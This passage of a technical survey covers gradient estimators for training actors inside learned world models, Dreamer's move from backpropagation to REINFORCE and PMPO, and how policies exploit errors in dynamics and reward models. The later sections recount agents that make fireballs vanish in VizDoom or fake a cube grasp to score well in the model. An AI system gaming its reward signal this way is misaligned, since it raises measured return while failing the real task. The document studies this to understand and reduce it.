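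Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* They confirmed that pathwise gradients stall on tasks with friction and with a ball bouncing off a paddle. They also trained actors on three standard robot tasks: a cart-pole, a four-legged ant with ground contacts made 10 times stiffer, and a one-legged hopper with contacts made 50 times stiffer. On the ant and the hopper, the best results came from averaging the two estimators according to their variance, separately for each step and each action component, without trying to detect discontinuities. The earlier method of Suh and colleagues, which reduces the weight of the pathwise estimate when the two estimates disagree too much, did no better than ordinary variance weighting, even after tuning. On the cart-pole, pathwise gradients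 alone did about as well as any mixture.

Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance matters more than hidden bias on such tasks. Their result narrows the earlier warning, but both studies used simulators with exact derivatives, whereas a learned model's derivatives contain errors.

### Accurate predictions with wrong slopes

World models learn to match recorded outcomes, but the training objective doesn't include a direct comparison of their slopes with the environment's. In the leaning pole example, if the actor pushed exactly a = −0.8s throughout the recorded data, every recorded transition satisfies s′ = 0.8s. A model that predicts 0.8s and ignores the push has zero error on this data, even though its slope with respect to the push is 0 and the true slope is 0.5. An actor trained through this model would get no gradient from the effect of its pushes on later states. Brody's problem with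 redundant inputs has the same cause. With random variation in the pushes, the lean no longer fully determines the push, so training can separate their effects.

Slopes can also be wrong when the inputs vary independently. Suppose the learned model is

s′ = 1.2s + 0.5a + 0.01 sin(100a)

The learned model's predictions are never off by more than 0.01. The slope of its predicted next state with respect to the push is 0.5 + cos(100a), which is 1.36 at a = 1 and −0.28 at a = 1.03. The second slope has the wrong sign, since a harder push would actually raise the next state. Doubling the ripple's frequency would double the largest slope error but leave the largest prediction error at 0.01, so low prediction error alone can't guarantee good derivatives.

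Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods*, but argue that prediction error can still help bound the slope error if the analysis also accounts for the model's complexity. If two curves bend only gently and stay close together over an interval, their slopes can't differ much. This argument doesn't cover the ripple, because the ripple's slope changes at a rate of up to 100 per unit of push. Nor does it cover the model that ignores pushes, because that model's data contain no two different pushes from the same state, so there is no interval over which to compare the curves.

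Small slope errors add up over a rollout. If the true factor is 1 and the model's is 1.05, the product is 2.08 after 15 steps, so the gradient is about twice as large as it should be. Clavera, Fu and Abbeel (2020), in *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic*, turn this into a general bound for an actor that maximizes H steps of predicted reward and a Q-function at the end:

gradient error ≤ c₁(H) · ε_f + c₂(H) · ε_Q

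Here ε_f is the largest error in the model's derivatives along the rollout, and ε_Q is the error in the critic's slope. The prediction errors themselves don't appear in the bound. The coefficient c₂ is (γK)ᴴ, where K limits how much the parameters' influence on the state can grow per step. The coefficient c₁ contains (γKL)ᴴ, where L reflects how strongly the model and actor respond to a change in state. When L is above one, the bound grows faster with H for errors in the model's derivatives than for errors in the critic's slope, because the model's errors also disturb the later factors in the product.

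The team tested this on a double integrator, a simple system where a force changes a velocity and the velocity changes a position. The equations are linear and the cost is quadratic, so the true gradient has an exact formula. With a learned model, the gradient error fell as very short rollouts were lengthened, then rose again. With the true dynamics, the error was lower because it came only from the critic. In this test, the model's derivatives were more accurate than the critic's, so the first few model steps helped until the model's compounding errors outweighed that benefit. On four simulated robots, removing the model steps from the actor's update severely reduced performance.

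### Making the model smoother

If steep derivatives cause the trouble, one remedy is to limit them. Zhang and colleagues show that the variance of the pathwise gradient has an upper bound containing

(L_f · L_π)⁴ʰ / N

where h is the rollout length and N is the number of sampled trajectories. L_f is the most the model's output can change per unit change in its input, and L_π is the same for the actor's response to the state; values below 1 count as 1. With L_f = 1.2, L_π = 1 and 15 steps, the numerator is about 56,000. Real variance can be much lower than this worst case, but when the team measured it during training on simulated robots, it did grow exponentially with rollout length.

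Their remedy, spectral normalization, divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. With suitable activation functions, the layer's output then changes by no more than its input does. Training without spectral normalization became unreliable with rollouts of 10 steps on a two-legged walker and 15 on the hopper. Adding it sharply reduced the gradient variance, and both learned well at those lengths.

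The limit reduces accuracy, because a model that can't amplify changes can't represent s′ = 1.2s. It also does nothing to prevent gradients from vanishing. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias directly in a simulator with exact derivatives and found that spectral normalization increased it but also improved the returns. On the hopper, an actor trained with the simulator's own derivatives needed about 20 times as many steps to reach a comparable return.

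Less accurate derivatives can train a better actor, and the wiggles in the cart-pole experiment suggest why. The actor needs the slope of the average return, and exact slopes along individual trajectories can be a very noisy guide to it. A smooth model removes some of that noise. It may also remove a real abrupt change in the dynamics, such as the point where a foot slips, so the benefit depends on the task.

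Ma and colleagues tried changing what the model takes as input. A transformer is a neural network that can draw on any earlier element of a sequence directly. It still doesn't shorten the product if it takes its own predicted states as input, because each prediction feeds into the next. Ma and colleagues prove that the policy gradient can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the transformer's derivatives stay bounded.

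An alternative is to give the network only the first state and the list of actions, and have it predict every later state in a single pass, so that no predicted state is used in a later prediction. For one attention layer of the transformer, the gradient then grows at most in proportion to H³, where H is the length of the rollout. Ignoring constants, this bound is 1 million for a 100-step rollout, whereas a gradient that grew by a factor of 1.2 at each step would reach about 83 million.

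On a double pendulum, where the agent chose only the starting angle of the inner arm, the true gradient exploded as the horizon grew, and so did the gradient through the transformer that took its own predicted states as input. The gradient through the action-only transformer stayed stable, and its predicted return was a smooth approximation of the real one. Policies trained through it did better than those trained through the exact simulator. On eight further control tasks, the action-only transformer was the only model that worked reliably as episodes grew longer, while the others struggled beyond 100 steps. These tasks had small state vectors, and the analysis assumes deterministic dynamics and a known reward function, so it is unclear whether the method would work with camera images or large random disturbances.

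### What a critic at the end changes

Most agents in this family keep the rollout short. If each step multiplies the gradient by 1.2, cutting the rollout from 15 steps to 5 reduces the product from about 15 to 2.5. The critic's slope at the last state then replaces the Jacobians of all later steps.

This exchanges variance for bias. Like the world model, the critic learns to match outputs, so its values can be accurate while its slopes are wrong. Any error in its slope also passes back through the rollout. With 15 steps and γ = 0.99, a factor of 0.8 per step shrinks the critic's error to about 3% of its size, while a factor of 1.2 multiplies it by 13. Longer rollouts therefore reduce the influence of a bad critic slope only when the discounted factors are below one. (How critics come to have such errors, and how the actor exploits them, is a separate matter.)

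A second bias arises because changing the actor's parameters also changes its actions after the rollout ends, but the gradient through a critic that takes only the state as input omits this effect. Starting rollouts from many states largely makes up for this, because later actions then receive gradients from rollouts that begin closer to them. How well this works depends on whether the starting states resemble those the current actor would visit. Zhang and colleagues include the mismatch between these two sets of states in their bound on the bias.

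They also derive how the best rollout length depends on the errors. For smooth dynamics, a smooth model and actor, and a discount factor near 1, it scales with

1/(1 − γ) · ε_v / (ε_f + ε_v)

where ε_v and ε_f are the slope errors of the critic and the model. If the model's error rises from equal to the critic's to nine times as large, the best length falls to a fifth. The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows the true slopes in a real environment. Clavera and colleagues treat the length as a setting to tune.

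Later work on drones has used similar rollout lengths. Krinner, Aljalbout and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models*, trained a racing drone with gradients through a learned latent model and compared rollouts of 5, 10 and 15 steps. They chose 10 to balance learning from little data against saving computation, and the resulting policy flew a real track without failures. Because longer rollouts require more computation, this choice doesn't show at what length the gradient begins to fail.

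In DiffDreamer, Li and colleagues exclude the derivatives of the learned latent states from the product. A physics simulator predicts the drone's motion and supplies gradients for smooth rewards, such as staying close to a target. A learned model predicts how the surroundings change, including the movement of the gates, but DiffDreamer blocks gradients through its latent rollout. A critic handles rewards without a useful gradient, such as passing through a gate. The method learned faster than agents that used only a world model or only a simulator, though it differs from them in several ways. It also requires an accurate simulator of the robot, which most tasks for world models lack. DreamerV3, a later Dreamer agent, needs no simulator and avoids the product by using REINFORCE.

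## How Dreamer moved from backpropagation to REINFORCE

The first Dreamer trained its actor only with pathwise gradients, which it computed by backpropagating through imagined rollouts. The latest versions still train on imagined rollouts but use REINFORCE, which makes sampled actions more likely when higher returns follow them and doesn't require differentiating the rollouts. Dreamer switched to REINFORCE for discrete actions in 2020 and for continuous actions in 2024.

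### Learning from returns without slopes

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the likelihood-ratio estimator applied to an actor's choices. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, and g(a) its payoff. The average payoff is the sum of π(a) · g(a) over all actions. The actor's parameters θ affect only the probabilities, so the gradient is

sum of g(a) · ∂π(a)/∂θ = average of g(a) · ∂log π(a)/∂θ

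The two sides are equal because ∂π/∂θ = π · ∂log π/∂θ. The payoff appears only as a number, and the program can compute ∂log π/∂θ exactly because it depends only on the actor.

REINFORCE can be applied to the earlier random-push example, where the push was θ + σε, with θ = 1 and σ = 1, and only the reward at s₁ counted. Here ∂log π/∂θ is ε. A draw of ε = 1 gives a reward of 0 and contributes 0 to the gradient. A draw of ε = −1 gives a reward of −1 and contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1. The average of these two draws is 0.5, as it was for the pathwise gradient. The two estimators also agree exactly when averaged over all possible draws, but the variance of a single sample is 1.88 for REINFORCE and 0.25 for the pathwise gradient.

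Subtracting a constant from every payoff can remove part of this extra noise without changing the average gradient, because probabilities always add up to 1 and ∂log π/∂θ therefore averages to zero. In the example, subtracting the average reward of −0.5 cuts the variance from 1.88 to 1.13. The effect is much larger when payoffs are far from zero. Adding 100 to every reward would raise the variance to about 9,800, and subtracting the new average would bring it back to 1.13. The number subtracted is called a baseline. Dreamer uses the critic's estimate for the current state as its baseline, and the return minus this baseline is the action's advantage.

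### DreamerV2 and the split by action type

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, adapted Dreamer to 55 Atari games. The actions in these games are discrete. The new agent, DreamerV2, also had discrete latent states: 32 variables with 32 possible values each replaced the first Dreamer's normally distributed numbers. The actor's loss at each imagined step combines both kinds of gradient:

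−ρ · log π(a|s) · stop(R − v(s)) − (1 − ρ) · R − η · H

R is the lambda-return, v(s) is the critic's estimate, and "stop" marks a quantity that the update treats as a constant. H is the entropy of the actor's choices, which replaces the noise that the first Dreamer added to its actions in the environment. The weight ρ sets the mixture of the first term, which is REINFORCE, and the second, which is the pathwise term, differentiated through the model and the critic. Hafner and colleagues chose ρ = 1 for Atari and ρ = 0 for continuous control, and found each choice "substantially better" in its own domain.

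"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" describes REINFORCE gradients as unbiased but noisy. They are unbiased with respect to the return estimated by the world model and critic, not the true return. The lambda-return includes the critic's values, so errors in the critic still give actions the wrong weight.

On Atari, the pathwise term needs the straight-through estimator at every sampled action and latent state. The program represents a choice as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the chosen position. It then passes on

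sample + probabilities − stop(probabilities)

The last two terms cancel, so the next layer receives the sampled choice. Only the middle term has a gradient, which goes to the probabilities.

A straight-through gradient can have the wrong sign, as a choice between two buttons shows. Let x be 1 for button A and 0 for button B, and suppose the learned payoff is x² − 1.5x. The payoff is then −0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the actor should choose A less often. The slope of the payoff is 2x − 1.5, which is 0.5 at A and −1.5 at B. If the actor currently picks A 90% of the time, the average straight-through gradient is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3, which makes the worse button more likely. REINFORCE uses only the two payoffs and gives the correct average of −0.5. The slopes depend on the payoff curve between 0 and 1, which training does little to determine because the recorded data contain only x = 0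 and x = 1.

Hafner and colleagues tested the two gradients separately, starting from a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2 that mixed them. Using only straight-through gradients lowered the score on 44 of the 55 games and raised it on 5. The median score, on a scale where a professional player scores 1, fell from 1.64 to 0.69. Using only REINFORCE had a much smaller effect, lowering the score on 24 games and raising it on 18. Mixing the gradients helped considerably on *James Bond* and *Seaquest*, but they found little or no benefit overall and stopped mixing them in the main Atari agent. They suspect that straight-through gradients are too biased to train a policy on their own.

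REINFORCE's noise is also easier to tolerate in imagination, where generating more samples requires only computation. During 200 million steps of play, DreamerV2 trained its actor on 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of inputs it received from the games.

For continuous control, the team reports the opposite result, that pathwise gradients work better, but gives no detailed comparison. The hardest example was a simulated humanoid that learned to stand up and walk from camera images, with 21 numbers in each action. A simple calculation suggests why pathwise gradients would help. Suppose the payoff is the sum of n action components, each with independent noise. The pathwise gradient for each component is exactly 1, with no variance. REINFORCE, even with the best constant baseline, has a variance of n + 1 for each component, because noise in the other components also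 changes the payoff. The variance is therefore 2 for a single motor and 22 for the humanoid. The pathwise gradient must still pass through discrete latent states, but it does not need a straight-through step for the action.

### One estimator for every task

DreamerV3 set out to learn many kinds of task with the same settings. In the January 2023 version, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, kept DreamerV2's split: pathwise gradients for continuous actions and REINFORCE for discrete ones. (The printed loss puts the return inside a stop-gradient, so it does not identify the estimator, but the text below it does.)

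The main change to the actor concerned the size of the returns. An entropy bonus that suits a game with returns near 1 would have almost no effect in a game with returns near 1,000. DreamerV3 therefore has the actor maximize

R / max(1, S) + η · H

where S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smoothed over time. If most returns lie between 0 and 500, the agent divides them by about 500. If they lie between 0 and 0.1, it leaves them alone, since enlarging them would also enlarge the noise. With this scaling, η = 0.0003 worked across all the tasks.

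In the April 2024 revision of the same paper, Hafner and colleagues use REINFORCE for continuous actions too. The loss at each imagined step, written so that the agent minimizes it, becomes

−log π(a|s) · stop((R − v(s)) / max(1, S)) − η · H

The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), uses the same loss. Neither paper gives a reason for the switch in its description of the actor or includes it in its list of what DreamerV3 changed. The journal version's ablations cover the techniques for handling different signal sizes and the signals that train the world model, but not the choice of gradient estimator.

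Any explanation is therefore an inference. The most likely reason is simplicity, since a single actor loss for all actions suits an agent meant to work without adjustment. Performance alone seems less likely, because the January 2023 version still used pathwise gradients for continuous actions and had already set new records on two sets of control tasks, one with camera images and one with direct measurements of the body.

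Stability may also have been a reason. Scaling the returns keeps the advantages in REINFORCE at a moderate size, but it doesn't limit a pathwise gradient in the same way, because that gradient also contains the product of Jacobians along the rollout. REINFORCE also saves memory, since it doesn't require storing every intermediate result of a rollout for a backward pass through the model. The bias from discrete latent states is a weaker explanation, because DreamerV2 had such states too and still did better with pathwise gradients on continuous control.

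Comparing the scores of the two DreamerV3 versions can't answer the question, because the revised agent also has a different recurrent network and replay buffer and trains its critic partly on recorded rewards.

### Dreamer 4 and the sign of the advantage

Dreamer 4 learns to play *Minecraft* from recordings, without acting in the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the recurrent world model with a transformer that generates each new frame's latent representation in four passes. They first trained the model and an initial policy on the recordings, then improved the policy on imagined rollouts. During this last stage, they kept the transformer fixed and updated only the policy and the critic, two small networks attached to it.

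The actor's objective, called PMPO, uses whether an advantage is positive or negative and ignores its size. The agent sorts all imagined steps into a set D⁺, where the advantage is zero or more, and a set D⁻, where it is below zero. It then minimizes

(1 − α) · (mean of log π(a|s) over D⁻) − α · (mean of log π(a|s) over D⁺) + β · (mean of KL(π ‖ prior))

With α = 0.5, the two sets have equal total weight. The last term, with β = 0.3, keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the initial policy.

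Suppose two imagined steps have advantages of 8 and 0.1. REINFORCE gives the first step 80 times the weight of the second. PMPO gives both the same weight, so the agent no longer needs to scale its returns. Hafner and colleagues chose PMPO partly for this reason, because Dreamer 4 learns 20 tasks with one policy and a task with larger returns would otherwise dominate the update. PMPO also averages positive and negative steps separately, so a rare outcome can have a large weight. With nine positive advantages and one negative, the negative step counts nine times as much as each positive one.

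The drawback of this simplification is that PMPO no longer follows the gradient of the average return. For example, an action A might earn 10 with probability 20% and −1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, while an action B earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 0. If the actor picks each half the time, an accurate critic predicts 0.6. A beats this prediction 20% of the time and B beats it 50% of the time. Without the term for the frozen copy, PMPO would therefore make B more likely, although A has the higher average. REINFORCE would on average make A more likely.

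| Version | Discrete actions | Continuous actions | Added to the return objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | pathwise, with straight-through steps | pathwise | nothing |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | REINFORCE | pathwise | entropy bonus |
| DreamerV3 (January 2023) | REINFORCE | pathwise | entropy bonus, scaled returns |
| DreamerV3 (April 2024 and 2025) | REINFORCE | REINFORCE | entropy bonus, scaled returns |
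| Dreamer 4 (2025) | PMPO | none in the *Minecraft* task | penalty for leaving the initial policy |

### Agents that still differentiate the model

Pathwise training continued after Dreamer switched to REINFORCE. Krinner and colleagues based their racing-drone agent on DreamerV3's world model, with a different sequence network, but trained the actor with pathwise gradients. The actor's loss at each imagined step is −R − η · H, the same as DreamerV2's with ρ = 0. They argue that gradients through the model reduce variance, especially when the dynamics are smooth.

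*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pathwise gradient for a less usual purpose, to guide exploration. Its method, RECON, learns from expert demonstrations instead of a task reward. A main policy avoids states where the world model is uncertain, while a second policy, the explorer, looks for uncertain states from which the main policy could still recover. RECON scores an imagined state by running the main policy from it for several steps and checking whether the behavior becomes similar to the expert's again. The explorer's update backpropagates through these steps while the model and the main policy stay fixed, so the gradient can indicate how changing the explorer's actions would make recovery easier.

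SuperMimic, the fluid-control method and DiffDreamer, all from 2026, also use pathwise gradients, although DiffDreamer gets them from a physics simulator. All of these agents control bodies or vehicles with continuous actions, the setting where DreamerV2 did better with pathwise gradients.

### What the change does to exploitation

DreamerV2's comparison measured game scores, not the gap between imagined and realized returns, so the effect on exploitation has to be inferred from how the estimators behave. For a smooth model with continuous random actions, backpropagation and REINFORCE have the same average, the gradient of the imagined return, but differ in the errors in individual samples.

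REINFORCE is much less sensitive to small, rapid errors in the model. The earlier model with a ripple,

s′ = 1.2s + 0.5a + 0.01 sin(100a),

predicts accurately but has unreliable slopes. Let the state be 0, let the payoff be s′, and give the push a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the ripple, the pathwise gradient has no variance and REINFORCE with a baseline has a variance of 0.5. The ripple raises these to 0.5 and about 0.505. Both estimators still average 0.5, the correct slope, because the random pushes cover more than a full ripple. REINFORCE hardly registers the error, though it was as noisy to begin with as the pathwise gradient becomes.

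An error that extends over a wide range of actions distorts both estimators equally. In the example with s₁ = 0.5a and a true reward of −(s₁ − 1)², the best push is 2, which gives a reward of 0. Suppose the reward model wrongly adds 0.5 for each unit of push. The actor then settles on an average push of 3 with either estimator. At that push, the model predicts a reward of 1.25, but the true reward is −0.25.

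REINFORCE can exploit an error that a pathwise gradient would usually miss. Suppose the reward model wrongly adds 1 whenever the push exceeds 1.5, and the actor's pushes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16% of the sampled pushes receive the false reward, so REINFORCE raises the mean. The false reward is flat on either side of the threshold, so it produces a pathwise gradient only at the jump. If the network represents the jump as a ramp 0.001 wide, only about one push in 2,000 lands on the ramp. The false reward is therefore likely to have no effect on a pathwise actor for many updates, for the same reason that the actor would have trouble learning from a real jump.

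Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate reward errors that averaging removes from those it leaves in place. They first add random noise to each reward, with an average of zero and no dependence on the states and actions so far. The REINFORCE gradient remains correct on average, and its variance grows by at most

σ² · H · W² / (K · (1 − γ)²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, H is now the number of steps in a rollout, K is the number of rollouts, and W² limits the size of the ∂log π/∂θ terms. Quadrupling the number of rollouts cuts the overall bound to a quarter.

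They then replace the noise with a systematic error b(s, a), so that the same state and action always produce the same error. If B is the discounted sum of these errors that the policy collects on average, the expected squared error of the gradient is

(variance of one rollout's gradient) / K + (size of B's gradient)²

Averaging more rollouts shrinks only the first term and leaves B unchanged. If rollouts have a fixed length, an error that adds the same amount to every reward does no harm, because B then doesn't depend on the policy. But an error that favors some actions over others changes the direction of the update.

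Timor and colleagues prove these results for rollouts in the true environment. By the same reasoning, REINFORCE on imagined rollouts gives, on average, the gradient of the imagined return, including any effect of errors in the dynamics model. A trained reward network fits the second case better than the first. Its parameters stay fixed while the actor learns, so its error for a given state and action does not change. Errors at different states can partly cancel, but the updates shift the actor toward actions whose errors are positive.

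The difference between noise and bias also affects how to spend money on reward labels, such as human ratings. Timor and colleagues show that if labeling a rollout costs c and gives a noise variance of σ²(c), the best price for limiting noise is the one that minimizes c · σ²(c). Doubling the price per label is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the variance by more than half. If it cuts the variance by less, the money is better spent on cheaper labels for more rollouts. This rule assumes that cheaper labels are noisier but not biased, since buying more labels doesn't remove bias.

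More training data can reduce the reward model's bias. In an experiment by Timor and colleagues, it helped the reward model much more than the dynamics model. They trained both on data from a synthetic environment built from random neural networks. Their fitted curves imply that ten times as much data would cut the reward model's squared error to about 11% of its previous value, but the dynamics model's only to about 78%. They note that the reward is a single number while the next state has many, and that the exact rates depend on the dimensions and networks used.

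Dreamer 4's objective limits the effect of very large errors, but a small error can still do harm if it changes the sign of an advantage. PMPO uses only the sign, so the update is the same if a false reward makes an advantage 1,000 instead of 1. If a much smaller false reward turns an advantage of −0.01 into 0.01, the step moves from D⁻ to D⁺, and the update raises the action's probability when it should have lowered it.

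## How a policy exploits errors in the dynamics and reward models

Whichever gradient estimator an agent uses, it adjusts the actor to raise the imagined return. For any policy, that number has two parts:

imagined return = realized return + model error

The update treats both parts alike. (Errors in the critic add a third part, left aside here.)

### How random error becomes optimism

Suppose ten policies would each earn a return of 10 in the environment, and the model's estimate for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The errors average zero, but an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate will almost always pick one estimated at 11, since the chance that all ten errors are negative is only about 1 in 1,000. The imagined return is then 11 and the realized return is 10. With two policies, the average overestimate would be 0.5, so searching over more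 policies increases the overestimate even when the model's errors are no larger.

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. So even if each policy's estimated return is correct on average, the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the best true return.

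Choosing among the ten policies does no harm because they are all equally good. Suppose we add an eleventh policy that is worth only 5, and the model's estimate of it is off by +7 or −7 with equal probability. Half the time the estimate is 12, so the agent picks that policy and loses half of what it could have earned. Selection favors options with large errors, and these are often the options the agent has tried least.

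Training an actor by gradient ascent has a similar effect to comparing a list of policies. The actor stops where the imagined return is flat, which is where any further gain from the error exactly cancels the loss in real reward. In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly added 0.5 per unit of push, so the actor settled at a push of 3 instead of 2. Far from the best real behavior, the slope of the real return is often steep enough to outweigh the error's slope, so the real and imagined returns rise together. Near the best behavior, the real return flattens out, and the error's slope determines which way the actor moves.

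If the model underestimates a good policy's return, the actor avoids that policy and misses the reward, but its imagined return isn't inflated. Sutton's maze agents missed a shortcut this way.

### A model with no error on its data

In a one-step example task, the actor chooses a push a between 0 and 3, and the reward equals the next position. The true next position is a for pushes up to 1 and 3 − 2a for harder pushes. The learned model predicts a next position of a for every push, which fits the recorded data perfectly because they contain only pushes up to 1.

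| Push | Imagined reward | Realized reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 |

The imagined reward has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the actor increases its push until it reaches the cap of 3. There the imagined reward is 3 but the real reward is −3, although a push of 1 would have earned a real reward of 1. Up to a push of 1, every update improves the real reward as much as the imagined one. Beyond that, each increase of 1 in the imagined reward lowers the real reward by 2. If the cap were 10, the imagined reward would be 10 and the real reward −17.

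Testing the model on held-out transitions wouldn't reveal the problem, because those transitions also come from pushes up to 1.

Missing data makes this example easy to construct, but exploitation can also occur when the data cover every action. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with actions between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly to a peak, then falls linearly to 0 at an action of 1. Suppose the peak has a height of 1 and lies at 0.99. The data are noiseless, unlimited and spread evenly over all actions, but the model can only be a straight line through the origin. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only about 0.003, because it is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range. The line is highest at an action of 1, where it predicts 0.995 but the true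 outcome is 0.

This kind of error is harder to detect than error from random noise. If noise in the data caused the optimism, a second model trained on fresh data would usually give the chosen action a lower and more accurate score. In the straight-line example, the second model would be identical to the first, so it would repeat the error. Bastani and colleagues show that a flexible model can have the same problem if its training pulls uncertain estimates toward zero, as many methods do to avoid overfitting. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, with employment outcomes designed so that no policy could beat random assignment. A standard method that used a fitted model both to choose assignments and to evaluate them still reported employment gains of around 60%.

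### VizDoom and the missing fireballs

The best-known case in a learned world model comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a VizDoom video game task where the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average score above 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a game where monsters shoot fireballs at the agent. They trained one network to compress each frame to 64 numbers, and a recurrent network to predict a probability distribution over the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller entirely inside this model. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that don't work in the real game. Some kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts,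 and others made fireballs disappear as they began to form.

The controller may have found it easier to exploit the model because it received the recurrent network's hidden state, the memory the model uses to generate what happens next. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, because the controller can look for actions that push the hidden state into favorable states.

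They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's samples are. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it over 100 episodes of the real game. The ± figures show how much scores varied.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
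| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | none | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the limit in the model and did slightly worse than random play in the game. But the result at 0.10 is not a clear example of a policy exploiting an error, because at that temperature the model almost always generated its most likely outcome, and the monsters never fired whatever the agent did. Nearly any policy would have earned a near-perfect score, so training had little to select for. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation because they depended on how the agent moved.

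At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the game than in the model, because the extra randomness had made the model harder than the game. Fireballs were less predictable, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. A trick that relied on one precise prediction would also have become unreliable. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less, and its score in the game fell to 753.

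An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES optimized the controller in this experiment, a single linear layer with 1,088 parameters. CMA-ES tries many parameter settings, keeps those with the highest total scores, and samples new settings near them. It needs only the final score of each rollout, so no gradient passed through the model, yet the controller still learned to exploit the flaw. Switching from pathwise gradients to REINFORCE therefore cannot prevent exploitation by itself.

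### The same problem in simulated robots

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) described the problem for simulated bodies such as a swimmer, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Its baseline agent fitted one neural network to recorded transitions. The agent alternated between collecting new data and training a policy on the network's predictions with pathwise gradients. It was given the true reward function, so errors in a rollout could come only from the network's predictions of the body's motion.

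This worked on simple tasks but was very unstable on harder ones. Kurutach and colleagues explain that the policy moved toward regions with little data, where the model's errors were in its favor. They regard this as a form of overfitting that the usual safeguards don't prevent. Regularization and held-out data help a network predict well on new samples from the same distribution as its training data, but policy optimization changes that distribution. They also tried using the policy's performance from held-out starting states to decide when to stop training it. This wasn't enough, because they still calculated that performance with the same model, which had the same errors.

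They then replaced the pathwise gradient with TRPO, a likelihood-ratio method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Learning became more stable and the final policies were much better, but some still earned high rewards in the model and low rewards in the real simulator. In one test on the swimmer with a single model, predicted performance rose during each round of policy training while real performance fell. TRPO removed the unstable gradients but did not stop the policy from exploiting the model, so these are separate problems, even though they can look alike in a learning curve.

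Recent systems with much larger models show similar behavior. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains a robot policy inside a world model that generates video. After the first round of training, the policy had learned to move in front of a cube instead of grasping it properly, because the world model had not captured the spatial details of that movement. With more examples of such cases in the model's training data, the next policy grasped the cube more precisely.

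Exploitation doesn't always appear, however. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns for an agent that optimizes its actions in a learned model and replans at every step. On the task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the differences were small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper gives the short prediction horizon and the replanning as likely reasons.

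### Reversed rankings

A more accurate model leaves less to exploit, but it may not leave nothing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when exploitation is possible at all. Let J(π) be the return of policy π in the environment and Ĵ(π) its return under the learned transition model, with the same reward function in both. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

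J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In the one-step task, let π always push with 1 and π′ always push with 3. In the environment, π earns a higher reward than π′ (1 versus −3), but the model predicts a higher reward for π′ (3 versus 1).

The definition concerns the order of the returns, not the size of the errors. A model that adds 100 to every return is very inaccurate, but it reverses no pairs, so an agent that maximizes the imagined return will still find the best policy. The VizDoom model at a temperature of 0.10 also had a large error, with a gap of nearly 1,900 steps between imagined and real survival, but it had almost no ranking to reverse because it gave nearly every policy the same score.

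The main theorem applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions, where a policy is a table of action probabilities. It covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy along with every policy whose probabilities are close enough to it. Such a set always contains a reversed pair unless one of the two transition models gives every policy the same return or both models rank all the policies identically.

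The proof compares the gradients of the real and imagined returns with respect to the action probabilities. Suppose slightly raising one probability increases the real return at a rate of 2 and the imagined return at a rate of 1, while for a second probability the rates are 1 and 2. Raising the first and lowering the second by the same small amount then changes the real return at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 and the imagined return at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1. A small step in this direction therefore gives a policy with a higher real return but a lower imagined return than a small step in the opposite direction.

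The same argument works whenever the two gradients point in different directions at any policy in the open subset, so avoiding a reversal requires them to point in the same direction throughout it. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement over this small region extends to all policies. The two models then rank every policy identically, which is the second exception.

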